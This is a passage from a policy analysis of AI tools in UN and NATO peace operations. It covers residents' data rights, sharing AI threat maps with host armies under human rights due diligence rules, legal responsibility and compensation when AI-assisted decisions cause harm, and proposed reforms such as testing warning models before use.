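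UN archives are also inviolable under a 1946 convention, so a government that wants to know who has been talking to the mission can't lawfully seize its files. The same rule prevents the tea seller from asking a Congolese court to order the mission to correct her file.

| Safeguard | Can a resident learn that data are held? | Object? | Correct them? | Complain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN data protection rules | On request, with broad grounds for refusal | Can ask the UN to stop or limit processing | Can ask, for personal data only | Review inside the UN |
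| UN guidance on digital technology | No individual right | Only through consultation | No procedure | Complaints process recommended in the 2023 draft for some risky tools |
| NATO human security principles | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure for data |
| UN status agreements | No individual right | Through the host government, if it is willing | No procedure | Claims for damage, not for wrong data |

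### Giving a threat map to the host army

A mission loses most of its control over information once another force has it. For example, the Congolese army might ask for a map on which an AI model has marked three villages in Ituri as likely militia hiding places.

Under the United Nations' *Human rights due diligence policy* (2013), the UN may not support outside security forces if there are substantial grounds to believe there is a real risk that they will commit grave violations, such as summary executions or torture, and the authorities fail to correct the problem. If the UN learns that a force it already supports is committing such violations, it must intercede with the authorities and, if that fails, suspend or withdraw its support.

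The policy's definition of support does not mention intelligence or maps, but it does include operational support for action in the field, such as "strategic or tactical planning". An army that uses the map to decide which village to surround is getting help with tactical planning, so the map should count as support. None of the listed exceptions, such as medical evacuation and human rights training, fits it. In its guidance on the policy, *Human Rights Due Diligence Policy on UN Support to non-UN security Forces* (2015), the UN tells staff to interpret exceptions narrowly. Staff also need not show that the map itself would help soldiers commit abuses, only that the soldiers may commit them while receiving support.

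If the mission treats the map as peacekeeping-intelligence, the UN Department of Peace Operations' 2022 guidelines on sharing intelligence mostly settle the question. They require the same human rights assessment before a mission shares any intelligence with outside security forces. Several people then take part in the decision.

- The mission's human rights staff assess the army's record and propose ways to reduce the risk.
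- Another office assesses the risk of sharing this particular map. For tactical information, the unit that collected it must agree.
- The head of mission, or someone with delegated authority, decides.
- The army accepts conditions in writing. It may not pass the map on without permission or use it to commit abuses, and it may use it only for purposes such as protecting civilians.
- An information officer enters the exchange in a register that the UN's internal auditors can inspect.

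If the army breaks the conditions, or the mission strongly suspects that it has, the mission must stop sharing data while it investigates. Urgent requests must go through the same checks, only faster.

These rules are strong on paper, but they have gaps that matter for AI. They apply only to material that counts as peacekeeping-intelligence, which the UN distinguishes from routine reporting. A map that a data office produces for a weekly briefing might therefore go to the army under ordinary information rules. The 2013 policy would still apply if the map counted as support, but someone would have to recognize that it did.

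The other gap concerns maps that update automatically. The guidelines call for a risk assessment of each product, but they let missions set a standard clearance for products they share regularly, with a list of approved recipients that staff might review every three months. That works for a monthly bulletin, but if the army can log in to a map that updates every hour, the model could add a fourth village at night and soldiers could set out for it before anyone at the mission has seen the change.

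The checks also don't require anyone to test the model. The human rights staff examine the army, and the UN Department of Peace Operations says the assessments are meant to find possible harm to the mission or its mandate. Even a disciplined army with a clean record can search the wrong village if the map is wrong. The mission should therefore send the map's error rate with the map. It should also withhold any rating based on a single source, because the army may be able to identify the source.

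Staffing may be the bigger practical problem. The United Nations reported that in 2021 some missions had no dedicated staff for the due diligence policy and had to borrow them from headquarters. A later report still found difficulties with access and monitoring. In March 2026 the United Nations Special Committee called for strict compliance and asked the Secretariat to strengthen accountability and report on gaps.

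Meanwhile, demand for sharing is growing. In a policy brief on the Congo, the Institute for Security Studies recommends that the Security Council plan for more intelligence sharing, a joint civilian and military early-warning mechanism, and a clear way to prevent the Congolese army's complicity in abuses. The order of these steps matters, because the army can receive a map within a week, years before a working system for investigating its soldiers could be in place.

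### Companies' copies and closed missions

Companies that supply drones or sensors may hold copies of the data this equipment records. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Peacekeeping-Intelligence* (2019) policy requires contracts for such equipment to make the data the UN's exclusive property and to set terms for storing and sharing it. Similar agreements should cover contingents' own sensors, where relevant.

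The rule on companies concerns tools that collect information, so it does not clearly cover software that only analyses it. Data ownership also gives limited protection. If a company has trained its classifier on drone footage of Ituri, deleting the footage does not undo the training, and the company can sell the improved product to an army elsewhere. To prevent this, a contract would need to forbid training on mission data, or at least require the UN's permission for it.

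Challenges Forum reports that some of the UN's technology partnerships have involved "ethically dubious" data-sharing agreements with defence contractors. It fears that people in host countries could become test subjects for immature technology. It also suggests developing tools with local universities and start-ups. These partners would know the languages better, but a government can pressure a local university much more easily than a company abroad, so working with them would not be safe everywhere.

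After a mission closes, the personal data it leaves behind can still endanger people. The mission in Mali closed in 2023, and the one in Lebanon, which has used Unite Wave, is about to close. Staff must delete personal data that no longer serve a legitimate purpose, unless archive rules require the UN to keep them. The data protection bulletin makes the head of an entity responsible for its data and lets the Secretary-General appoint someone else, but it has no section on closures and does not specify who takes over when the entity ceases to exist. A resident who sends a request about their data a year after the closure may find that nobody at the UN knows which database to search.

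When a mission leaves, the host army keeps the information it has already received, including the threat map. The army's written promises still apply, but the human rights officers who could have noticed a breach have left. The United Nations gave its withdrawal from Mali as an example of these monitoring problems, and the United Nations Special Committee specifically asked for the due diligence policy to work during transitions. Before leaving, a mission could cut off live access, ask for sensitive maps back and name an office to answer requests. The army can still keep a copy, so the surest protection is not to share names at all.

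### Whose consent?

A host government's consent is not the consent of the people under a mission's drones, and the UN's data rules do not require theirs. Their consent is one of seven legal bases for using personal data, and another is that the mission needs the data to carry out its mandate. This is reasonable up to a point, because a mission could hardly ask permission from everyone in a drone image, or from a militia leader. Even when a mission does ask, the UN requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, but a woman who depends on a patrol for her safety may not feel free to refuse its questions.

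People who agree to one use of their data can be harmed by another, as a humanitarian case shows. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the UN refugee agency had shared Rohingya refugees' data with Bangladesh, which passed the data to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled. Refugees said nobody had told them this would happen. The agency disputed the account and said it had asked for the refugees' agreement.

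Where individual consent is impractical, communities can still have a say in matters such as where drones may hover, how long the mission keeps footage and whether the army may see it. OHCHR warns organisations to watch for imbalances of power in such consultations and not to overestimate how much people trust them. In Ituri, for example, a village chief might welcome a camera over the market that a minority family sees as a threat.

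There is little published evidence on what residents want. Missions already survey people about radio and security, so they could add questions about drones and AI at low cost, but there is no clear public sign that they have. The people who called for independent checks at the Internet Governance Forum probably had closer ties to technology policy than to residents of places like Ituri.

Evidence from women's groups in mission areas is even scarcer. Challenges Forum suggests that AI communication tools could make more room for women's leadership in political processes, but this expert proposal does not establish that women's groups have asked for such tools. Missions need to consult these groups separately because women can face different risks. If a woman shares a phone with her husband, a call from the duty officer to check an alarm may reveal to him that she has been talking to peacekeepers.

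### The case for collecting more

People who want missions to collect more data have a strong argument, because a wrong entry in a database is usually less serious than a massacre that nobody saw coming. The UN's due diligence policy requires staff to assess the risks of withholding support as well as the risks of giving it. In its draft guidance, OHCHR accepts that a technology may harm some rights while saving lives, and asks organisations to weigh the two and explain their choice. Under the guidance, organisations should assess a new tool before a crisis begins, so that the assessment does not delay help. If they could not do so and the likely benefits outweigh the harms, they may use the tool first and assess it as soon as possible afterwards.

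Strict limits on sensitive data can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. A mission that records nothing about ethnicity will struggle to discover that its model produces fewer warnings for one community than for another. The mission could keep ethnic data in a separate file that only a few people may open, and only to test the model.

But the need for warning mostly justifies collecting information about places and events. To send a patrol, the duty officer needs to know which road the armed men took and how reliable the report is. She seldom needs to know the tea seller's ethnicity or opinions, or to keep a permanent record linking the tea seller to her call to the radio station. The mission also depends on people like the tea seller for its best warnings. If an armed group punishes one informant after a leak, the others will stop answering the phone, and the model will have less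 data from the places where attacks are most likely.

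## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision causes harm?

If an armed group punishes an informant after a leak, her family will want someone to explain what happened, discipline whoever was at fault and pay for the harm. Existing law assigns much of this responsibility. The UN is usually responsible for what its missions do, and contributing states prosecute their own soldiers. But the people harmed can seldom enforce these duties, because the UN and NATO are immune from lawsuits and the UN decides most claims against itself. These obstacles existed before AI, which mainly makes it harder to find out what went wrong and whose mistake it was.

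### Whose act was it?

Responsibility depends first on whether the act is attributable to the UN, NATO or a contributing state. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out rules on this in its *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations* (2011). The articles are not a treaty, but courts use them. They hold an organisation responsible for an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

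An organisation acts through its organs and agents. An agent can be anyone, paid or unpaid, whom it assigns to help carry out its functions. A computer program is not an agent, so lawyers have to look at the people who installed it, set it up or relied on it. A supplier's engineer who runs a warning model inside a mission might be an agent of the UN, but a company that only sells the licence probably isn't. The organisation also answers for agents who break its instructions while acting in an official capacity. A mission therefore can't escape responsibility by showing that an analyst used a chatbot without permission.

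Soldiers are a harder case because their own state keeps disciplinary and criminal authority over them. Under article 7, their conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation has "effective control over that conduct". The test is who actually directed the act, whatever the agreements between the UN and the state provide. In Somalia in the 1990s, several contingents consulted their own governments before following the UN force commander's orders. The International Law Commission considers it difficult to attribute such operations to the UN. It also accepts that the same act can be attributed to both an organisation and a state.

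Dutch courts applied these ideas to Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys in July 1995. Dutch peacekeepers had forced men sheltering in their compound to leave. In 2008 a court in The Hague attributed the battalion's conduct to the UN alone, because it found too little evidence that the Dutch government had told the soldiers to ignore UN orders. In 2011 an appeal court held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three of the men, because the state could have prevented their removal. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 2013.

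In a later case about some 350 men, the Supreme Court in 2019 held the state liable for 10 per cent of the relatives' losses, its estimate of the chance that the men would have survived if the Dutch soldiers had let them stay.

With AI, the evidence of control would include who chose the software's settings. If mission headquarters chose the alert threshold and ordered the patrol, the UN had control. If a government supplied its battalion with an image classifier and ordered the soldiers to rely on it, a court could find that the state had control or shared it.

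### UNMIK and KFOR before the European Court

In Kosovo the UN and NATO worked side by side, and one decision of the European Court of Human Rights covered both. In March 2000, two brothers found an unexploded NATO cluster bomb in the hills near Mitrovica. It exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and blinding his brother Bekir. Their father complained that French troops in KFOR had known about the bombs but failed to mark or clear them. Ruzhdi Saramati, the other applicant, complained that KFOR commanders had detained him from July 2001 until a court convicted him in January 2002, although Kosovo's Supreme Court had earlier ordered his release.

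In May 2007, the European Court of Human Rights declared both complaints in *Behrami and Behrami v France; Saramati v France, Germany and Norway* inadmissible. It attributed the conduct of UNMIK, the UN's civilian mission, and KFOR to the UN, which is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

| | UNMIK | KFOR |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Part of the UN | NATO-led force that the Security Council authorised |
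| Who directed it | The Secretary-General's special representative | NATO commanders |
| Conduct at issue | Failure to clear the bombs, which the Court considered UNMIK's task | Saramati's detention |
| Whose act, according to the Court | The UN's | The UN's |
| Where residents could complain | A human rights advisory panel, from 2006 to 2016, and a claims process | Claims offices of KFOR and the contributing states, but no human rights panel |

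*International Security Presence in Kosovo and its Human Rights Implications* (2019) points out that KFOR was not subject to the Secretary-General or to UNMIK's head. The Court nevertheless attributed KFOR's acts to the UN because the Security Council had "ultimate authority and control". The International Law Commission objected that operational control matters more, because ultimate control hardly implies any part in the act. In 2008 the Secretary-General also distanced himself from the Court's test, writing that the UN's responsibility would extend only as far as its effective operational control.

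Residents with a complaint about KFOR could therefore be referred back and forth. The Court treated the UN as responsible for KFOR's actions, but the UN's position was that responsibility lay with whoever had commanded the soldiers. *A Credibility Gap* argues that the contributing nations should answer instead. In 2011 the Court held Britain responsible for its troops' detention of a man in Iraq, but it did not overrule its Kosovo decision. British courts have since followed the Kosovo approach in two cases, according to *What's Wrong with Behrami and Saramati*. A driver whom KFOR's software wrongly flags could be referred back and forth in the same way before anyone examines the software.

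### Immunity and the UN's own claims process

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it waives its immunity. In return, section 29 requires the UN to provide appropriate ways to settle private-law disputes, such as claims for injury or damaged property. A 1951 agreement gives NATO a similar immunity and a similar duty.

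The UN's model agreement with states that host peacekeeping missions provides for a standing claims commission, with one member from the UN, one from the host government and a chair chosen jointly. The United Nations (1996) reported that no mission had ever used one, and there is no known example since. Missions use local claims review boards instead. A typical board has the mission's chief administrative officer, its heads of finance and general services, and a legal adviser. If the board approves a sum within its limit, the claims unit offers it to the claimant, who signs a release in exchange for payment. Most claimants accept, and they have little choice because the organisation they are complaining about investigates and decides the claim.

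The General Assembly limited these payments in June 1998 through resolution 52/247, the UN General Assembly's *Third-party liability* (1998).

- **Deadline.** A claimant has six months from the harm, or from discovering it, and in any event no more than one year after the mission's mandate ends. The Secretary-General may accept late claims in exceptional circumstances.
- **Ceiling.** The UN pays at most $50,000 for one person's injury, illness or death, a sum that United Nations (1998) confirmed when the budget committee approved the text.
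- **Kinds of loss.** The UN General Assembly's *Third-party liability* (1997), the draft of the resolution, restricts payment for injury or death to economic loss, such as medical bills, lost earnings and burial costs. It excludes pain and suffering, and ties the amount to local standards of compensation.

The rule on economic loss may matter more than the ceiling. A tea seller who earns $3 a day makes about $1,100 a year, so 20 years of lost earnings would come to about $22,000. The family of a foreign engineer on $60,000 a year would reach the ceiling with ten months of lost earnings. The deadline after a mandate ends can also be harsh. The United Nations reported in 1996 that claims increase sharply when a mission winds down and loses many of the staff who handle them.

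The UN also pays nothing when the force commander decides that "operational necessity" caused the damage. The United Nations explained in 1996 that the commander must have believed in good faith that the action was necessary. The action must also have been strictly necessary rather than convenient, with little or no time for a less destructive option, and it must have been part of an operational plan and caused only proportionate damage. A red marker on a screen would not meet those conditions by itself.

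On 29 May this year, the International Law Commission adopted new draft guidelines on first reading, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). The guidelines recommend that states respect organisations' immunity and that organisations give private parties access to justice. Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, explains that the duty to provide for dispute settlement covers more than the private-law claims in section 29. It is still a duty to make an effort, with no guarantee of a result.

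### Cholera in Haiti and lead in Kosovo

The UN's response to the cholera outbreak in Haiti shows how narrowly it has interpreted section 29. In October 2010, peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti, and sewage from their camp polluted a river. Nearly 10,000 people died and more than 800,000 fell ill. Lawyers submitted claims for 5,000 victims in 2011. The UN replied in 2013 that the claims were "not receivable", because considering them would involve reviewing political and policy matters.

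American courts dismissed a lawsuit by Haitian victims against the UN, and in 2016 an appeals court confirmed that the UN keeps its immunity even if it offers victims no other way to settle their claims. The European Court of Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion in 2013, when relatives of the Srebrenica victims wanted to sue the UN. In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians and announced a $400 million plan. The plan depended on voluntary contributions, and states gave only a small fraction of it.

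In northern Mitrovica, UNMIK housed displaced Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian families in camps on land that a nearby smelter had contaminated with lead. Some lived there for more than ten years, and many children had dangerous levels of lead in their blood. The UN rejected their compensation claims in 2011, saying they amounted to a review of how UNMIK had carried out its mandate. In 2016 UNMIK's advisory panel found that the mission had violated the rights of 138 complainants and recommended compensation. The UN expressed regret in 2017 and set up a voluntary trust fund for community projects. The fund attracted hardly any money and was not meant to compensate individuals.

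The UN can pay when a government presses it to. After the UN's operation in the Congo in the 1960s, Belgium took up about 1,400 of its nationals' claims. The UN accepted 581, agreed to pay $1.5 million, and deducted that sum from what Belgium owed it. People have no such advocate when their own government ignores them or is the reason they need peacekeepers.

### What suppliers owe, and to whom

A software company under contract to the UN or NATO owes its duties mostly to that buyer. The standard UN contract is governed by its own terms rather than by any national law, according to the United Nations special rapporteur on disputes involving international organizations. If negotiation fails, the parties go to arbitration, where private arbitrators decide the case, usually out of public view. Arbitration is rare, and in a United Nations memorandum (2024) the UN Development Programme reported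 only four cases in 15 years, all with suppliers.

The UN's general conditions of contract require suppliers to cover third-party claims arising from their own acts or omissions, and to cooperate with UN investigations. These terms are quite strong, but the promise to cover claims helps a victim only if the UN first recognises her claim. A large software company may also insist on its own licence terms, which exclude liability for decisions customers make with its product.

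It is also hard to prove that a predictive model is defective. Suppose a supplier promised that its model would catch 80 per cent of attacks. When the model misses one, the supplier can truthfully reply that it expected the model to miss one in five. If the model misses 35 out of 100, the mission has a much better case, because a model that met the promised rate would miss that many less than once in a thousand times, if its errors are independent. The mission can prove this only if it has kept a record of every forecast and every attack.

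### The attack that the model missed

Suppose a warning model in South Sudan gives a village a low risk score. The duty officer sends her last available patrol elsewhere, and attackers kill nine people in the village.

| Who | Must explain? | Can someone impose a sanction? | Must compensate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | Yes, to an internal inquiry | The UN if she is a civilian, her own state if she is a soldier | No |
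| Force commander | Yes, to the head of mission | The UN can dismiss the commander | No |
| Mission | Yes, to UN headquarters | Headquarters can replace its head | Its board can consider claims |
| UN | To the Security Council, politically | No court can | Probably not in practice |
| Contributing state | If it influenced what its troops did | Its own courts and voters | Possibly, if it controlled the troops |
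| Supplier | To the UN, under the contract | The UN can end the contract or exclude the company from others | At most to the UN |

The UN has punished failures to protect people. When fighting broke out in Juba, South Sudan, in July 2016, peacekeepers failed to protect civilians and aid workers. After an independent investigation criticised the mission's leadership, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon dismissed the force commander, a Kenyan general. Kenya then said it would withdraw its troops in protest. Punishing a commander can therefore lead a country to withdraw soldiers the UN has trouble replacing. Officials may be reluctant to take that risk when the commander can point to an AI program's reassuring score.

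The villagers would have much more trouble getting compensation. Attackers, not peacekeepers, killed their relatives, and the UN would probably treat the claim as a complaint about how it carried out its mandate, as it did in Haiti and Mitrovica. Serb families also had difficulty when they sued Britain, alleging that British soldiers in KFOR had failed to protect their relatives from abduction in Kosovo in 1999. In 2016 the High Court in London rejected their human rights claims because it attributed KFOR's conduct to the UN.

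A contributing state's courts may offer victims the best chance of compensation, as Dutch courts did after Srebrenica. The Dutch method, which awards damages in proportion to the chance of avoiding harm that victims lost, also suits decisions based on software that estimates probabilities. Suppose a properly chosen threshold would have put the village on the officer's list, she could send patrols to half the listed villages, and a patrol deters an attack half the time. The villagers would then have lost a one-in-four chance of escaping the attack, and a court could award them a quarter of their losses. But the court would need the model's scores and the patrol records, which belong to the UN, whose archives are inviolable.

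### The shooting after a wrong match

At a UN checkpoint in eastern Congo, a classifier wrongly matches a pickup to an armed group. The driver brakes late, and a soldier shoots and kills him.

| Who | Must explain? | Can someone impose a sanction? | Must compensate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Yes, to the unit and national investigators | Only the home state can prosecute | Not usually in person |
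| Commander | Yes, for the orders and for how soldiers used the match | The UN can remove the commander, the home state can punish | Not usually in person |
| Mission | Yes, through its inquiry | Headquarters can discipline its civilian staff | Its board decides the claim |
| UN | Yes, to member states | No court can | Yes, within the 1998 limits, unless an exemption applies |
| Contributing state | Yes, to the UN on the outcome of its investigation | Its own courts can hold it liable | To the UN, for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
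| Supplier | As its contract with the state or the UN requires | The customer can end the contract | Depends on the contract and national law |

The UN's duty to pay is clearest in this case because a peacekeeper caused the death directly, but whether the family receives anything may still depend on how the UN classifies the shooting. If it was part of combat, the UN pays only when its soldiers violated the law of armed conflict, and a careful soldier can make a reasonable mistake without violating it. If the checkpoint was operating normally, compensation depends on whether operational necessity excused the shooting. The same classifier error could therefore lead to compensation for the family of a man killed in ordinary traffic but not for the family of one killed in a firefight.

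Under the UN's model agreement with contributing states, the soldier's government has ten working days to tell the UN whether it will investigate serious misconduct. If the government does not respond, the UN may start its own inquiry but cannot try the soldier. In many legal systems, a soldier who honestly and reasonably believed that a threat was imminent has a defence, and the classifier's match could support it. Prosecutors would need to know how the match appeared on the screen, how often soldiers had seen false matches and what their officers had told them.

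A software update can quickly erase that evidence. When United Nations member states discussed sexual abuse cases in March, they stressed that the UN must share information with the governments concerned in time to preserve evidence. A shooting that involves AI requires an equally prompt response.

The model agreement also weakens a state's financial incentive to test the AI software it supplies. The UN handles third-party claims about both the personnel and the equipment that a state provides, but it can recover the money from the state only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct by the personnel. If the state sent a bad classifier and its soldiers used it carefully, the UN would bear the cost.

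In KFOR, the family would usually have to claim from the country whose soldiers fired, under that country's rules. In July 1999, British soldiers in KFOR fired at a car in Pristina and killed two men, and in 2004 the High Court in London held the Ministry of Defence liable under ordinary English civil law. A claim in a national court can succeed where a human rights claim fails, but the family needs a lawyer abroad and a country whose law permits the case.

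### The leaked phone number

Suppose a data officer in Ituri uploads a file of contacts to a translation service that the UN has not approved. Hackers break into the service, and an armed group finds the tea seller's phone number beside a report about its fighters. She flees before the group reaches her.

| Who | Must explain? | Can someone impose a sanction? | Must compensate? |
|---|---|---|---|
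| Data officer | Yes, to managers and investigators | The UN can impose discipline, up to dismissal | Not to her |
| Commander | If soldiers collected or shared the file | The UN can remove the commander, the home state can punish | No |
| Mission | Yes, through its head, who is responsible for its data | Headquarters can act against its head | Its board could consider a claim, with doubtful prospects |
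| UN | Inside its own review system | No court can | Doubtful unless someone injures her or damages her property |
| Contributing state | If its soldiers leaked the data | Its own courts can hold it liable | Depends on its law |
| Supplier | To its customer, and to regulators where the law requires it | Regulators or the customer | Possibly directly to her |

It is usually easier to find out who uploaded a file than why a model gave a village a low score, because ordinary computer logs may record the upload. The UN can discipline the data officer, and may waive her immunity if she committed a crime. The tea seller's problem is getting compensation. Under the International Law Commission's rules, an organisation can be legally responsible even if nobody has suffered material damage. But the claims resolution covers injury, illness, death and property, and excludes "moral anguish". If the tea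 seller has lost her stall and her home town but nobody has touched her or her property, a claims board could easily conclude that she is owed nothing.

If the armed group kills her, her family can file a claim, but they may miss the six-month deadline, which runs from the harm or from its discovery. The family would learn of her death at once but might learn about the leak only two years later. On a strict reading, the period would already have ended, and only the Secretary-General could accept the claim as an exception.

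Unlike the UN, the translation company usually has no immunity. If the company is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation may apply even though the tea seller lives in the Congo. The regulation allows claims for distress as well as financial loss, so in principle she might have a better claim against the company than against the mission. But she would have to find out the company's name, find a lawyer in Europe and prove that the armed group got her number from this leak and not from a neighbour.

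If a soldier in one of KFOR's liaison teams leaked a contact's phone number, the soldier's government would be responsible for disciplining them, and its rules would largely determine whether the contact received any compensation.

### Old obstacles and new ones

Missions could remove every AI tool and victims would still face immunity, the missing claims commissions, low payments, disputes over attribution and states that decline to prosecute. The cholera outbreak in Haiti is the clearest evidence. Genetic tests linked the strain to Nepal, and the UN's own experts later concluded that its personnel were the most likely source. Although no algorithm obscured the cause, the victims received no compensation through the UN's claims process.

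AI adds four problems, though none is entirely new. Opaque reasoning comes closest to being new. An inquiry can ask a liaison assistant why he thought a road was safe and compare his answer with what he had told others. A complex model may combine hundreds of inputs into one score, and even its developers may be unable to give a reason that an officer could have checked. But an inquiry can rerun a saved model, unlike the assistant's judgment, with one input changed. For example, it could add a missing patrol report and see whether the score would have triggered an alert.

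Investigators can reconstruct an AI-assisted decision only if someone has saved the model and its data. Missing logs are a separate problem from opaque reasoning and are easier to avoid. If the supplier replaces the model every Friday and the map shows only current scores, nobody can later reconstruct what the duty officer saw on Tuesday. Missions also lost paper records before they used AI, but adding a new entry to a notebook didn't erase the earlier ones, as updating an AI system can.

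Responsibility has long been hard to assign in bureaucracies because many people contribute to a decision, and AI adds people outside the chain of command. Müller and colleagues observe that when a system fails, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook those who fitted the system into the organisation. In the village case, that would mean investigating the supplier and the duty officer but not the data officer who knew that reports from one district had stopped. At the checkpoint, the person who chose the wording on the screen may have contributed as much to the harm as the soldier who read it.

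Vendor secrecy also existed before AI, but it matters more when the product influences a judgement. A mission can usually establish whether a driver was speeding without knowing how the lorry's engine works. But it may need the training data, test results and known faults to establish whether an officer should have trusted a score, and the supplier may regard these as trade secrets. Even if the supplier showed them to arbitrators in private, the villagers might never learn what they contain.

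### Does AI create a true responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. He argued that if a machine's behaviour develops in ways its makers cannot predict and its users cannot control, nobody has enough control to deserve blame for what it does. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. The programmer may have warned that the weapon could choose unexpected targets, the commander did not choose the target it hit, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow argued that blaming any of them would be unfair, yet someone must be answerable for wrongful deaths in war.

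West (2024), a law professor and former Canadian army officer, takes the opposite view in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, arguing that the existing rules on command and state responsibility are sufficient. A commander who deploys a system must make a conscious decision for the particular situation, based on knowledge of the system, the target and the surroundings. To do so, commanders need predictable systems, training and discipline. A commander who uses a system without understanding it is answerable for that choice.

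West's argument is more convincing than Sparrow's for most peace operations, partly because Sparrow's assumes a weapon that selects its own target. In all three hypothetical cases, people made the relevant decisions when they chose to rely on the model, set its threshold, opened fire or uploaded the file. The UN or a state can also be responsible without any individual being guilty of a crime, so an honest mistake by the duty officer does not by itself rule out their responsibility.

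But West writes mainly about targeting in armed conflict, and the legal doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable only when they fail to prevent or punish crimes that their subordinates commit. A program can't commit a crime, and an officer who reasonably trusts it has probably not committed one either, so there may be nobody who is criminally liable for the missed attack. The same would be true if the officer had reasonably trusted an honest but mistaken informant, and few people would call that a gap in the law.

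Even if AI only makes proof harder, that may be enough to defeat a villager's claim. She has six months to submit it, the records belong to an organisation she can't sue, and the supplier owes her no explanation. A court could overcome this difficulty by ordering disclosure, but she may have no way to do so. AI can therefore create an accountability gap in practice, where no one can be made to explain, face a sanction or provide a remedy, even though the law still holds someone responsible.

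Even with better proof, an inquiry can blame an official for neglecting a duty only if the official had one. If no rule required anyone to test the model in South Sudan or approve its threshold, investigators might reconstruct every step and still find that each person did what the job required. The UN could be responsible as an organisation, but no individual would face a sanction. This would happen because nobody had assigned the task to an office, rather than because a learning machine is unpredictable.

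## Which reforms are proposed, and what stands in their way?

Velomahanina Razakamaharavo, a researcher at UCLouvain in Belgium, called for rules on AI in peace operations before NATO or the UN system had agreed on principles for it. *Putting Humans at the Centre* (Razakamaharavo, 2020) covers how to govern both the integration of AI into peace support operations and its deployment there. The two stages need different safeguards. A mission integrates a warning model when it buys the program, connects it to the incident database and sets the alert threshold. It deploys the model when a duty officer starts relying on the alerts. The right to override an alert helps the officer during deployment, but it doesn't let her correct a bad threshold set during integration.

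### The UN and NATO in 2019, and since

Razakamaharavo wrote in *An overview of Artificial Intelligence in peace operations* (2019) that many people at the UN feared AI and few were working out how to live with it. Neither the peace operations department nor the Special Committee was specifically discussing the use of AI in peacekeeping. Money was short, and a new policy could take two to ten years to implement fully.

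NATO was further ahead. Its largest exercise of 2018 had more than 20 AI experiments, including one on finding and treating wounded soldiers. But NATO held much of its discussion of ethics in private and left out people at the grassroots.

Razakamaharavo wanted the UN and NATO to examine the ethics of every use of AI, not only autonomous weapons, and to introduce regulations. They also needed to test AI, write it into doctrine, win over all the contributing countries and start training people.

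Some of the proposed changes have happened. NATO's six principles and the UN's ethical principles both cover more than weapons, and the Special Committee now discusses AI. NATO has also become much faster at acquiring technology. The 2019 essay quoted an estimate that the alliance took 16 years on average to turn an idea for a military capability into something usable, but NATO bought Maven in six months. The estimate for new policies still looks about right for the UN, which launched Unite Aware in 2017 and took eight years to bring it to a third mission.

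The other requests remain largely unmet. NATO's peace support doctrine has no section on AI, its principles do not bind KFOR's non-NATO contributors, and neither organisation has a regular way to ask residents about the software it uses.

Razakamaharavo later argued, in ACCORD's *Implications of Emerging Technologies on Peace and Security in Africa*, that the United States and its allies dominated the governance of military AI and shut African governments out. Many of those governments took part only in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Companies and foreign states were testing face recognition and other technology on Africans without their knowledge. Razakamaharavo called for a bigger African role in international forums and more local regulation.

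African governments have begun to discuss AI through the African Union, whose Peace and Security Council held a ministerial meeting on it on 16 April 2026. Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism* lists data protection, technical capacity and human control of military AI among the issues the Union still has to address. About half of all UN peacekeeping missions are in Africa, so the UN would find it hard to ignore shared demands from African governments.

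### AI terms in mandates and agreements

The Security Council could require a mission to report each year on the AI tools that influence where it sends patrols. This would fit the NYU Center on International Cooperation's proposal to make AI a regular part of the Council's work on particular countries. The reports would cost little, but requiring them would take nine votes in the Council and no veto.

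Agreements with host states could be more detailed. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the 2026 review of peace operations proposes formal agreements between the Council, the Secretariat and the host state on a mission's purpose and each side's responsibilities. Challenges Forum's *Adapt and Advance* (2025), which reports on a conference in Accra, suggests a similar "strategic compact" to make backing out politically harder. Such an agreement could specify whether a mission may run drone footage through a classifier and who may see the results, though neither proposal is specifically about AI.

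Host-state sovereignty is the main obstacle. Mali's military government forced the UN mission there to leave in 2023, and other governments know they can do the same. The Institute for Security Studies doubts that formal agreements would solve this problem, because such agreements could put the host state's interests first. A government might agree to a warning model only if the model ignored attacks by its own soldiers, or if its army could use the map.

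The UN could respond by specifying what a government may refuse and what it may not change. For instance, the government could be allowed to ban drones over a barracks, but not to decide which incidents count as attacks. Challenges Forum similarly warns missions against being used to keep a regime in power. If the UN also published the AI terms in local languages, residents would at least learn that software plays a part.

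Soldiers from contributing states may bring software that the force commander knows nothing about. The UN could amend its model agreement with these states to require them to declare AI in their equipment, disclose test results and preserve records after an incident. States revise the manual that contains this agreement only every three years. In the meantime, the Secretariat could ask for the same information when it inspects a unit before deployment. It may hesitate to turn away a unit with good drones because its paperwork is incomplete, but the force commander could still keep undeclared software out of the mission's shared map.

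### A test before use and an owner afterwards

In May 2025, Tuvdendarjaa noted that the UN had no unified, binding policy on AI in peacekeeping. Challenges Forum recommends turning the existing ethical principles into operational protocols and adding standards specifically for peace operations. It also recommends that algorithms be transparent, auditable and compatible with human rights.

The UN's data protection rules require an assessment, but it does not include a test of whether the tool works. A useful test for a model that rates villages could have four steps.

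1. An analyst runs the model on last year's records and counts the attacks it would have missed, separately for each district.
2. The model then runs for three months without showing its ratings to duty officers. The analyst compares them with the choices staff made on their own.
3. The force commander chooses a threshold that suits the number of patrols available.
4. The head of mission approves the model for one stated use, or rejects it.

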